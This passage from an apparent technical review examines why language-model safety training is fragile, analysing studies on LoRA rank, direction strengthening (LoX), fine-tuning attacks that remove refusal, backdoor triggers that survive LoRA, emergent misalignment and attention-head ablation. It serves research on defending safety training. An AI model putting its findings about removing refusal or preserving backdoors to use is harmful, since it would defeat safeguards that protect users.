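Perin and colleagues came fairly close to the direct test by aligning the same model with different amounts of data and then attacking it. They used DPO on 22,500 to 65,600 preference examples. What they call the effective rank is the smallest r for which

ASR(original weights + top r directions) − ASR(aligned model) < 0.01,

where ASR is the attack success rate. With 100 test requests, this rate changes in steps of 0.01, so the truncated model may not comply with even one more request than the aligned model does. They tried 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 directions. Their result of 6 for Llama-2-7B with the most safety data therefore means that 4 were too few and 5 might have been enough. They warn that the number can vary because a language model grades the answers.

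None of the four models in the table complied with any of the test requests before the attacks. The last three columns give the attack success rate, in percent, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, on the general instructions in Alpaca, and on the ten examples that turn the model into an obedient agent.

| Model and safety examples | Directions sufficient to retain safety | Mathematics | Alpaca | Obedient agent |
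|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 3 | 47 | 69 | 69 |
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | 6 | 11 | 32 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B, 22,500 | 3 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B, 65,600 | 3 | 22 | 69 | 37 |

Rank evidently does not account for most of what determines robustness. In Llama, the higher-rank model was much more robust to the two harmless datasets but less robust to the obedient-agent attack. It had also been trained on almost three times as much safety data, which could by itself explain its advantage. In Mistral, more data left the rank at 3, but robustness improved against some attacks and worsened against others. The Llama and Mistral models trained on 22,500 examples also had the same rank, but after mathematics training one complied with 47 percent of requests and the other with 12 percent.

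Some of these differences are noise. The obedient-agent figures are averages of three runs, and for the Mistral model with more data the runs gave 68, 0 and 42 percent. The mathematics figures are uncertain too. For the Llama model with the least safety data, the paper gives 33 percent in its text, 47 percent in one table and 53 percent in another. For the one with the most, it gives 15, 11 and 15 percent. The paper describes the experiment the same way each time and does not explain why the results differ. Separate training runs or inconsistent grading could be the cause. More safety data helped against mathematics training whichever figures are right, but a 20-point gap between two versions of the same result is as large as many of the effects in this literature.

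### What happens to the safety directions

To test their idea that fine-tuning counteracts the strongest directions of the safety update, Perin and colleagues took the output directions of the update's top k pieces and measured how much of a change to the weights lies along them:

R = ‖part of the change along the top k directions‖ / ‖whole change‖.

They computed R for the safety update alone and again for the total change after fine-tuning on mathematics. R fell in every model, and the models in which it fell less kept more of their safety. This relationship was stronger when k was small. They conclude that fine-tuning erodes the directions responsible for safety.

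However, R can fall even if fine-tuning leaves those directions alone. Fine-tuning adds a new update to the total, which makes the denominator larger. Suppose the new update has e times the energy of the safety update and is unrelated to it, so that only a fraction f of its energy lies along the safety directions by chance. Then

R_after² = (R_before² + e·f) / (1 + e).

The fraction f is k divided by the number of rows in the matrix. Its average over the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-2-7B is about 0.002 for k = 10 and 0.4 for k = 2,000. The table gives the formula's results for the model with 65,600 safety examples, using e = 2.1.

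| k | R before fine-tuning | R after, measured | R after, if the new update is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.366 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.526 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.756 |

A single value of e reproduces all four measurements almost exactly. For the model with 22,500 examples, e = 5 fits to within about 0.01. Mathematics training plausibly produced the larger update, since its learning rate was ten times that of the safety training.

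The measurements therefore match what we would expect if mathematics training had left the safety directions unchanged. R fell less in the model with more safety data because its safety update was larger relative to the update that followed. This calculation is approximate because the published values are averages over many matrices, and a small but decisive cancellation in a few of them might not show up in the averages. But the fall in R is not evidence of cancellation. If the safety directions survived, fine-tuning must have bypassed them, as Wei and colleagues suspected from their experiment with frozen weights.

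### Strengthening a few directions

The best evidence in LoX comes from changing the safety update and attacking the model again. Perin and colleagues add an extra copy of the top k pieces, multiplied by a factor α:

W + ΔW + α(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ).

Setting k = 6 and α = 1.25 makes the six strongest directions 2.25 times as strong and leaves the rest unchanged, without further training.

This made Llama-2-7B much harder to attack. The attack success rate was 7 percent instead of 52 after fine-tuning on Dolly, 9 percent instead of 63 after training on 100 harmful examples, and 9 percent instead of 32 after Alpaca. The model could still learn new tasks. Its accuracy in mathematics after fine-tuning was 36.5 percent, compared with 37.1 percent for the unmodified version.

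This edit lowers the stable rank by roughly 70 percent but greatly improves resistance to further training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a low stable rank made safety fragile. The stable rank falls because the edit multiplies the square of the largest singular value by about 5 but raises the total energy much less, since even the top ten directions hold only about 15 percent of that energy.

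The edit also makes the update larger, so size might explain the improvement. To check, Perin and colleagues strengthened the top 100 directions, the top 500 or all of them. Against Alpaca, strengthening only six worked best at every value of α they tried, even though strengthening more directions enlarges the update more. The results against the obedient-agent attack are less consistent. The table gives the average attack success rate over three runs, and the rate for the unmodified model is 84 percent.

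| Directions strengthened | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98 | 94 | 47 | 42 |
| 100 | 77 | 55 | 7 | 38 |
| 500 | 69 | 50 | 58 | 68 |
| All | 51 | 86 | 85 | not run |

At α = 0.5, strengthening all the directions worked best, and strengthening only six made the model easier to attack. At α = 1, strengthening 100 worked best. The 42 percent figure for six directions averages three widely different results: 12, 38 and 77 percent. Still, the lowest rates came from making a limited number of directions much stronger, which suggests that strength along those directions matters more than how many directions the update uses.

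Strengthening six directions works better than strengthening all of them partly because it does less damage to the model. Before any attack, the model's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.08, and it fell to 1.79 with six directions strengthened and to 1.53 with all of them. At α = 1.25, the model with all directions strengthened often wrote nonsense. Even with six, it sometimes answered harmful requests with just "No". A model that gives such short answers might score well on a safety test for reasons unrelated to how deeply it has learned to refuse.

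The method also has limits as a defense. It raised the success rate of the obedient-agent attack from 69 to 81 percent in the Llama model with 22,500 safety examples, and it did not help against mathematics training at a learning rate of 0.0001. It still helped against longer training on Dolly, where the attack success rate at each version's most helpful checkpoint was 33 percent with the edit and 60 percent without it.

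### Predicting harm from a finished update

Researchers can also measure many finished updates and check which measurements correlate with harmful behavior. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Roi Paul measured 38 LoRA updates to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All had a rank limit of 8, but their measured ranks could differ. Ten came from fine-tuning on the preferred answers in Anthropic's hh-rlhf data and served as a healthy baseline. Eight came from DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favor harmful answers. Six came from DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed. Paul made another ten without training, by computing directions in the model's internal state associated with refusal or flattery and writing them into the LoRA matrices. The remaining four were left over from a pilot.

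Paul gave a simple classifier three kinds of measurement from each matrix: the size of the update, its shape (stable rank, entropy effective rank and similar quantities), and how well its main directions matched those of an average healthy update. The classifier distinguished every pair of categories without error, including the two kinds of reversed preference, which differed only in their data. The test sets had only two to five updates per category.

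Rank contributed something to this success. In a preliminary test with six updates, the shape measurements alone separated the two kinds of reversed preference perfectly, while the size measurements did worse than chance. In the main experiment, however, the classifier relied mostly on direction, giving it on average ten times as much weight as shape and thirty times as much as size. For some updates, averaging over the whole model would have hidden the difference. In the pilot, behavior had diverged the most after 600 steps of training on reversed harmlessness, yet the mean stable rank, entropy effective rank and size were all within 4 percent of their healthy values, and only the pattern across layers showed the difference.

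Paul then tested the models on 330 harmful requests. Those trained on reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6 percent on average, compared with 15.3 percent for reversed helpfulness and 11.2 percent for the healthy models. Across these 24 models, the classifier's estimate of how likely an update was to be unhealthy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. (Here "rank" refers to the order of the models and has nothing to do with matrices.)

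The classifier rated nearly every healthy update at about 0.001 and all the others at about 0.999, so this result doesn't show that the shape of an update predicts how harmful a model will be. Labeling ten models healthy and fourteen unhealthy could give a correlation of up to 0.85 without any information about how harmful each one was. Among the eight models trained on reversed harmlessness, the size of the update had a correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. But longer training made both the update and the harm larger, so size may only have measured how long the model had trained.

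After learning from DPO updates, the classifier failed completely on the updates made without training, rating every one of them healthier than every DPO update. This might mean that the signs of harm depend on the training method, but these updates had also broken the model, which produced only incoherent text. Either way, the experiment concerns updates that weaken safety, so it does not test how well a safety update resists being undone.

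The broken models also show that safety is hard to measure after fine-tuning. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, rated 99.4 percent of their output as unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 of the answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem after ordinary fine-tuning in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and it began to answer harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard judged many of these answers unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27 to 49 percent.

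Whether training appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the test. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, it was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. They used LoRA ranks of 16 and 64 but mostly report averages or the best settings, so the effect of rank is unclear. Researchers comparing ranks would need to check that their models still wrote coherent answers, since incoherence could easily be mistaken for lost safety.

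Rank and behavior could also be correlated because both depend on how the model was trained. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, pretrained 108 small models with different settings and measured the entropy effective rank of each model's last matrix. The best models tended to have a high rank, but rank did not reliably predict how well a model would learn from fine-tuning, and how much it forgot was largely independent of rank. Batch size and weight decay, which keeps weights small, strongly affected rank. They measured whole matrices rather than updates, but differences in training settings could confound comparisons between updates too.

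### The rank of later training

A behavior's resistance also depends on the training that follows. In deliberate attacks, limiting the rank of the attacker's update makes hardly any difference. *TamperBench* (2026) attacked 21 models and scored how harmful their answers became. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the average score was 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA, which limits the update's rank. A low-rank change is enough to remove refusal, so an attacker has little reason to want a higher rank.

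Rank may matter more when the later training is harmless. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, studied image generators that developers had trained not to produce things such as nudity or violence. They fine-tuned these models on ordinary captioned photographs, using LoRA with ranks of 4, 8 and 16. Their robustness score is

1 / (1 + e^Δ),

where Δ is the increase in a harmfulness score and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A higher LoRA rank gave a lower robustness score for each of the four safety methods tested, in three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. With a method called UCE in version 1.5, for example, the score fell from 0.923 at rank 4 to 0.671 at rank 16.

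These scores make the effect look larger than it probably is. If harmfulness doesn't change, Δ is 0 and the score is 0.5, so a score above 0.5 means the model became safer. Reversing the formula gives Δ. The table lists the resulting values for version 1.5, assuming harmfulness is in percentage points, as the definition of the benchmark's safety score implies.

| Safety method | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
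|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | +1.4 | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| SPM | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| UCE | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| ESD | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.9 |

Raising the rank from 4 to 16 increased harmfulness by 1.3 to 2.1 points. The effect was consistent but small, and with two of the methods the model was still safer than before fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues suggest that a low-rank update is unlikely to disturb safety because it is confined to a small part of the weights. However, an update with a higher rank limit may also be larger, and size alone could cause the same increase in harmfulness. The safety method mattered more than the rank, since the gap between the best and worst methods was about 5 points at every rank.

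Rank can also affect whether training instills an unwanted behavior. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-large, an older text-classification model, on data altered to simulate an attack. In one attack, they flipped the labels of random examples. In the other, they added a short string of symbols to some examples and gave them all the same label, so that the string would become a backdoor trigger.

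Liang and colleagues tried LoRA ranks from 4 to 512. Flipped labels reduced accuracy more at low ranks, with a sharp drop below about rank 16 on one dataset, but models trained at high ranks were more likely to learn the backdoor. They explain the backdoor result by the way LoRA condenses its input to r numbers, where r is the rank. When r is small, an example with the trigger looks much like the same example without it, so the model has difficulty learning to treat the two differently.

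Their theory predicts that the spread of LoRA's random starting values has a similar effect. At the same rank, a smaller spread made the model more resistant to the backdoor but hardly affected its resistance to flipped labels. The comparison between ranks is flawed because the learning rate at high ranks was a tenth of the rate at low ranks. Also, a backdoor that is hard to learn at low rank may not be easy to remove once the model has learned it.

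### Backdoors that survive LoRA

Removing a backdoor is a closer parallel to removing safety. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) considers a model that already contains a backdoor when its new owner fine-tunes it on clean data. The trigger was a rare word, and the table shows its attack success rate (how often it still worked) after fine-tuning on movie reviews.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
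|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78 | 100 | 7 |
| RoBERTa | 14 | 100 | 6 |
| LLaMA | 34 | 100 | 2 |

A high rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for removing the backdoor. Full fine-tuning removed at least some of it while LoRA left it intact, a difference usually attributed to LoRA's low rank. But RoRA, Luong and Chen's modified version of LoRA, nearly eliminated the backdoor with the same rank limit as LoRA (8 for the two smaller models and 16 for LLaMA). Full fine-tuning also failed on a different task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the trigger still worked at least 98 percent of the time in all three models.

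Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's failure to the strength and direction of its updates. They analyze a simple classifier with a single weight matrix. On an input with the trigger, the original weights favor the attacker's label by at most an amount proportional to ρσ_W, where σ_W is the largest singular value of the original matrix and ρ measures how effective the backdoor is. The LoRA update favors the correct label by at least an amount proportional to sγσ_Δ. Here s is the factor that scales the update, σ_Δ is its largest singular value, and γ measures how much better the update matches the clean task than the trigger. The correct label is certain to win if

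s > (ρ / γ) · (σ_W / σ_Δ).

This formula does not include the update's rank, so a rank-1 update can overcome the backdoor if it is strong enough and points in the right direction, and a weak update can fail at any rank. In practice, the largest singular values of LoRA updates were far smaller than those of the original weights.

To test the role of strength, Luong and Chen took a finished LoRA update and made it stronger without retraining or changing its rank. The backdoor was unaffected at first and then abruptly stopped working, as the formula predicts. Strengthening the update further, by a factor of 128, also reduced accuracy on clean data. RoRA avoids this loss of accuracy by also changing the training. It randomly switches off parts of the original weights so that the update has to learn more of the task, and it penalizes the update's overlap with the original matrix's main directions.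 After training, it scales up the updates in the top three layers until each is about as strong as the original matrix.

The comparison somewhat favors RoRA because its figures are the best of several runs, while those for ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning come from an earlier paper. The sweep over ranks covers only RoRA. The attack success rate stayed low at every rank, with a slight rise at rank 64. A similar sweep for ordinary LoRA would have tested the usual explanation more directly.

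In these results and in LoX, the role of strength is clearer than the role of rank. Strengthening a safety update along a few directions helped it survive later training, and strengthening a later update helped it overcome an older behavior. The results also make it hard to generalize about how much LoRA training can erase. Rank-16 training on 400 conversations removed the safety behavior in *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, while LoRA training on thousands of clean movie reviews left a backdoor intact. The models and behaviors were very different, but one relevant difference may be that a backdoor doesn't activate on clean data, so the training never penalizes it.

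### Narrow training with broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that low-rank training can produce broad behaviors, even though it can change less of the model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including some that expressed hostility toward humans. It is unclear whether the rank limit was partly responsible.

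Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposes that limiting the rank of the update contributed to the broad misalignment. At a high enough rank, a model could learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. Under a tight rank limit, it may be easier to amplify something the model already has, such as a malicious persona that would write such code, and this persona then affects other answers too. At very low ranks, the model might not learn anything new. Misalignment should therefore be most common at intermediate ranks.

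To test this, Cundy repeated the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. The model learned to write insecure code better at higher ranks. Average misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50, and then declined, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

This is weak evidence, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Other questions showed different patterns. Above rank 192, Cundy stored the model's weights in a 4-bit format so that it would fit in memory, which could have contributed to the decline at the highest ranks. The scoring may also have contributed, because it excluded incoherent answers, and models that had learned the coding task better more often answered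 ordinary questions with code, which tended to count as incoherent. Misalignment remained statistically significant at high ranks, so a tight rank limit can't be the only cause.

Other experiments show that a very low rank can be enough to produce broad misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues did so with a single rank-1 LoRA update, using bad advice in ordinary language instead of insecure code. The peak near rank 50 may therefore be specific to insecure code, which is harder to learn than a tendency to give bad advice.

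The same group later offered a different explanation in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally, and succeeded only when they penalized changes to its answers to unrelated questions. Without the penalty, training favored general misalignment, which fit the training data more efficiently. On this account, a behavior spreads when the general version is easier to learn than the narrow one. That depends on what the model already represents and what the training penalizes, neither of which is determined by a rank limit alone.

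## Other properties of an update that may explain robustness

In LoX and in the backdoor experiments, the strength and direction of an update mattered more than its rank. Researchers have proposed several other explanations for the fragility of safety training, which concern the update itself, the training before or after it, or the parts of the model that carry out refusal.

### Directions that matter for everything

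Some defenses assume that the main directions of the alignment update are specific to safety, so that a developer could protect a model by controlling how later training moves along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the top k output directions of the alignment update, written as the columns of a matrix U, and kept only the part of a later update that lies along them:

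UUᵀΔW.

The later update came from training on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. For comparison, the researchers also used randomly selected directions from the alignment update and, separately, the directions of a random matrix.

Neither kind of later update was concentrated in the top directions. The share of energy that survived grew in proportion to k and was about the same for all three sets of directions. But with equal energy, the part along the top directions tended to improve mathematics more after mathematics training and to increase harmfulness more after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behavior in general and are not specific to safety.

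Keeping the top directions often gave results close to those of the controls. In Llama 3.2 1B, harmful training raised the average harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping three-quarters of the directions gave a score of 3.66 with the top directions and about 3.55 with either control. Harmfulness depended far more on how much of the update remained than on which part remained.

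The researchers also tried to remove harmful behavior from a model trained on mathematics data mixed with 20 percent harmful examples. Deleting the part of the update along the top alignment directions lowered harmfulness no faster than deleting random directions, and it reduced mathematical accuracy more.

Qwen2.5-7B is a possible exception. The mixed training raised its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 and its mathematical accuracy from 74 to 81 percent. With only the part of the update along the top quarter of the alignment directions, harmfulness was 1.56, compared with about 1.40 for the controls, while accuracy was 75 percent in every case. These directions therefore seem to have contributed more to harm than to mathematics. However, keeping 99 percent of a random matrix's directions lowered harmfulness from 1.96 to 1.63. That drop is hard to explain when almost the whole update remains,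 so the 0.16 difference between the alignment directions and the controls may not mean much.

Comparing the updates directly also gave no sign of a separate region for safety. Harmful updates overlapped more with mathematics updates than with the reversed alignment update. Training pretrained models only on safe answers produced safety updates that overlapped most with mathematics updates. But this measure compares only output directions, so two pieces, u₁v₁ᵀ and u₁v₂ᵀ, overlap completely even if v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and the pieces respond to different inputs. Safety could therefore still be distinct in which inputs activate it.

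### A narrow safe region

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about the alignment direction, which they define as the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's. They found that the aligned weights could move much farther along this direction than along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning update before safety broke down. The ratio was about 13 in Llama-2, 44 in Qwen-2 and 67 in Gemma-2. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin that extends along the alignment direction. The basin must end somewhere, since moving far enough backward along that direction restores the unaligned model.

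Their defense adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖part of ΔW perpendicular to the alignment direction‖².

The penalty was tested by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The share of harmful answers was 56.0 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 14.4 percent with the penalty. Accuracy in mathematics was slightly higher with the penalty, at 26.0 percent compared with 23.8 percent. Both runs used LoRA with r = 8, so the rank limit can't explain the difference.

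The penalty may work mainly by keeping the update small. In a model with seven billion parameters, almost all possible movement is perpendicular to any one direction, so penalizing perpendicular movement is nearly the same as penalizing all movement. Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing movement along the alignment direction. This didn't reduce harm, which is unsurprising because it leaves nearly all movement unpenalized. A penalty on the total size of the update would be a better control.

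This reading treats the alignment direction as one long list of weight changes. If the paper's projection formula were instead applied to each weight matrix separately, the projection would keep everything for a square matrix whose alignment update has full rank, and the penalty would always be zero.

Unrelated directions in a space of seven billion dimensions are normally almost perpendicular, typically with a cosine similarity of about 0.00001. This weakens another argument by Yang and colleagues, that the alignment direction encodes safety because harmful updates are almost perpendicular to it, with an average similarity of 0.0006. Their random directions had a similarity of 0.0085, far above 0.00001, which suggests that they didn't compute similarity over all the weights at once.

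Measurements in both papers suggest that harmful training does not mainly reverse the alignment update. The papers differ on whether a defense can reduce harm without losing useful learning, partly because their interventions happen at different times. Ponkshe and colleagues remove directions from a finished update, which also removes anything the model learned for the task in those directions. The AsFT penalty applies during training, so the model can find another way to learn the task. AsFT shows that a constraint on training can largely separate harm from usefulness, but it doesn't show that the alignment direction is responsible.

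### A pull toward earlier behavior

Safety may also be fragile because later training tends to return a model to its pretrained behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two connected springs, in which the weaker spring stretches more. The larger a dataset, the stiffer its spring. Their theorem considers a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller third one. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the other two changes at rates related by

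change in fit to alignment data ≈ k × change in fit to pretraining data,

where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. The relation holds up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data, the fit to the alignment data would deteriorate on the order of 10,000 times as fast.

The theorem assumes that the answers in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common answers and many rare ones. It also assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them in sequence, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward the model for predicting its pretraining data. The theorem therefore explains why a model that has to fit all three datasets at once would favor the largest, but not why fine-tuning on something else should bring back pretrained behavior.

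In their experiments, which are closer to practice, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, and the researchers think this is because the models had nearly returned to their pretrained behavior. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The rank of the safety update would not predict an effect of pretraining data.

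More safety data evidently doesn't always make safety more fragile. In Perin and colleagues' experiments, it made Llama-2-7B more vulnerable to the obedient-agent attack but much less vulnerable to training on harmless data. Ji and colleagues' attack used the opposite of the safety data, so their result may apply mainly to deliberate attacks.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether alignment is easier to reverse than to continue. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions used different answers, so the loss may have been lower only because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

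*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) looks for this pull inside the model. The paper hypothesizes that long early training establishes a dominant pattern of behavior, and that alignment moves the model only a short way from it. The researchers used the model's training history to compute a reversion direction that points back toward the earlier pattern. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on harmless data and measured how its internal states changed. The change had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with the reversion direction after the first update and 0.65 by step 20.

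Blocking movement along this direction reduced harmful answers from 19.0 to 8.5 percent after 100 steps, with little loss in task performance. This is better evidence than the similarity alone, because training gives internal states so much structure that many directions could pass the paper's comparison with random directions. However, the final similarity was −0.21 rather than zero, so blocking did more than cancel the pull, and the model ended up moving somewhat away from its earlier behavior. The paper doesn't claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

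The reversion direction describes internal states, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared weight updates. Many different weight changes can have the same effect on internal states, so a model can return to its earlier behavior without reversing the original weight update.

### Curvature

Springer and colleagues explain how harmless training could reach a small set of safety-critical directions, even though the earlier calculation about random changes suggests it should miss them. Even if the first step is perpendicular to all of these directions, the gradient changes as the weights move and may begin to point toward them.

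For example, take a model with two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. Safety depends only on y, and the loss on the new task is

L = −x − cxy.

At the start, changing y alone would not reduce the loss, so training moves only x. But once x has grown, increasing y also helps, and it helps more the larger x becomes. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the loss of safety is λy²/2, it equals

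λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Here λ is the sharpness, meaning how quickly safety declines as y changes, and c is how strongly the two weights are coupled.

Springer and colleagues generalize this to a full model under three conditions. The model's sensitivity, as measured by the Fisher matrix, must lie almost entirely in a few directions. The new task's gradient must start nearly perpendicular to those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss must bend the training path toward them. They also assume that the aligned model already gives exactly the desired probabilities to answers on the safety data, though they say a weaker assumption is enough. Their analysis covers continuous gradient descent over a short time, whereas real training takes discrete steps and usually uses a more complicated optimizer.

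The proof also seems to have a gap, because its lower limit on the damage includes an error term that can grow with the cube of the total movement. Since x moves in proportion to t, this error could be as large as some multiple of t³, which exceeds any multiple of t⁴ when t is small enough. The fourth-power law therefore doesn't follow from the limits as stated. The two-weight example has no such error, and a more careful calculation might remove it from the general case.

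A sudden loss of safety would not be specific evidence for the law either. If the new task's gradient points partly along sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows with t², which is faster at first than under the law. This may be true of many real tasks.

The experiments test parts of the theory but not the fourth power. Springer and colleagues found that the Fisher matrix for safety was concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires. Measuring the coupling was too expensive, so they used a simpler overlap score:

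ΔWᵀFΔW,

where ΔW is the finished update written as a list of numbers, F is the Fisher matrix for safety, and both are compressed by random projection. With full fine-tuning, training on harmful answers, bad medical advice or risky financial advice gave higher scores than three harmless datasets did. The score failed to pick out one set of ordinary instructions chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, it had no clear relationship to harm.

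Doubling an update quadruples its overlap score even if its direction stays the same, so a high score could be due to the update's size. Computing the score also requires the finished update, so people can use it to flag possible problems in a model only after training, though they can do so before testing.

Guo and colleagues give a somewhat different account of curvature. They found that alignment reduced the model's overall sharpness, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrated the sharpness in late feed-forward matrices. On their account, the model still represents whether a request is harmful, but fine-tuning disrupts the connection between that representation and refusal. The sharp directions that matter may therefore come partly from the later training. If so, no measurement of the safety update alone could fully predict how long safety will last.

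### Spread over components

Refusal can also be fragile because it depends on a few attention heads, the parts of each attention layer that process the text in parallel. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly their output lined up with the refusal direction, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, switching off 50 of its 1,024 heads made the model give detailed answers to harmful requests it had refused. The most important heads were similar across harmful requests in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and several kinds of jailbreak reduced their contribution.

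The harmfulness rate can be misleading when researchers switch off many heads. With 200 heads off, Qwen-7B-Chat began 46 percent of its answers with a statement that the user's meaning was unclear. Those answers were harmless because the model failed to interpret the prompts, not because its safety had recovered.

Huang and colleagues then trained models with random attention heads switched off at each step, which prevents refusal from relying on any particular head. Afterward, refusal depended on more heads and the models were more resistant to jailbreaks. This result, like Coalson and Hong's, doesn't show that the models would also resist further training.

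How widely an update is spread over components is different from its rank. In a typical 4,096 by 4,096 attention output matrix, each of the 32 heads corresponds to 128 columns. A rank-1 update uvᵀ can change what every head contributes, as long as v has nonzero entries in each head's columns. An update confined to one head can have a rank as high as 128, but switching off that head removes its entire effect.

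Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared how different kinds of training distribute refusal within a model. They trained pretrained models to refuse using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether each request is safe, or a preference method called ORPO. They then measured how much individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks affected refusal. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with attack success rates in percent on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests, and the StrongREJECT set, which contains both direct and disguised ones.

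| Model and training | Main influences on refusal | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | One attention head, which suppresses refusal | 47.8 | 34.3 |
| Llama, reasoning | One feed-forward block | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama, preference | Several feed-forward blocks | 21.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemma, supervised | Evenly spread | 44.2 | 31.0 |
| Gemma, reasoning | Uneven, mostly feed-forward blocks | 38.6 | 7.9 |
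| Gemma, preference | Evenly spread | 3.4 | 0.0 |

The spread of refusal alone doesn't determine how well a model resists jailbreaks. Among the Llama versions, the one with the most widely spread refusal was also the hardest to jailbreak. But Gemma's supervised and preference versions both had evenly spread refusal, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.2 percent of the time against the supervised version and 3.4 percent against the preference version. Gemma's reasoning version was safer than its supervised version even though its refusal was less evenly spread.

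"Concentrated" is also a confusing description of the supervised Llama model, because its most influential head worked against refusal. Switching that head off should make the model refuse more. Relying on a few components is a weakness only if those components support refusal.

The training data may explain some of the preference method's advantage. The supervised versions learned from 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while the preference versions learned from a separate set of 11,179 prompts drawn from safety data. A model can also lower its attack success rate by refusing more of everything. After preference training, Gemma refused 31.6 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with only 0.8 percent after reasoning training. Refusing more isn't the whole explanation, though, since supervised Llama refused 59.6 percent of these requests and still complied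 with almost half of the jailbreaks.

### When safety training happens

It is hard to use rank to measure how deeply a model learned safety during pretraining. There is no separate safety update to measure, because the change from the random starting weights includes everything else the model learned.

In the theory of Ji and colleagues, a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring, so safety data included in the large pretraining dataset should be harder to displace. O'Brien and colleagues also intervened early, by filtering the pretraining data, but filtering doesn't make refusal itself more durable.

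Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning is an intermediate option, and it is known to make the new behavior last longer. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* investigates why, using Pythia-70M. The researchers varied the share of fine-tuning data in the mixture, then trained the model on pretraining data alone and watched the fine-tuned behavior disappear. For each step δ, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into two parts:

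gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its curvature. The first part is positive if the step directly conflicts with the fine-tuned behavior. The second can be positive even without a conflict, because the loss may rise steeply on either side of the current weights.

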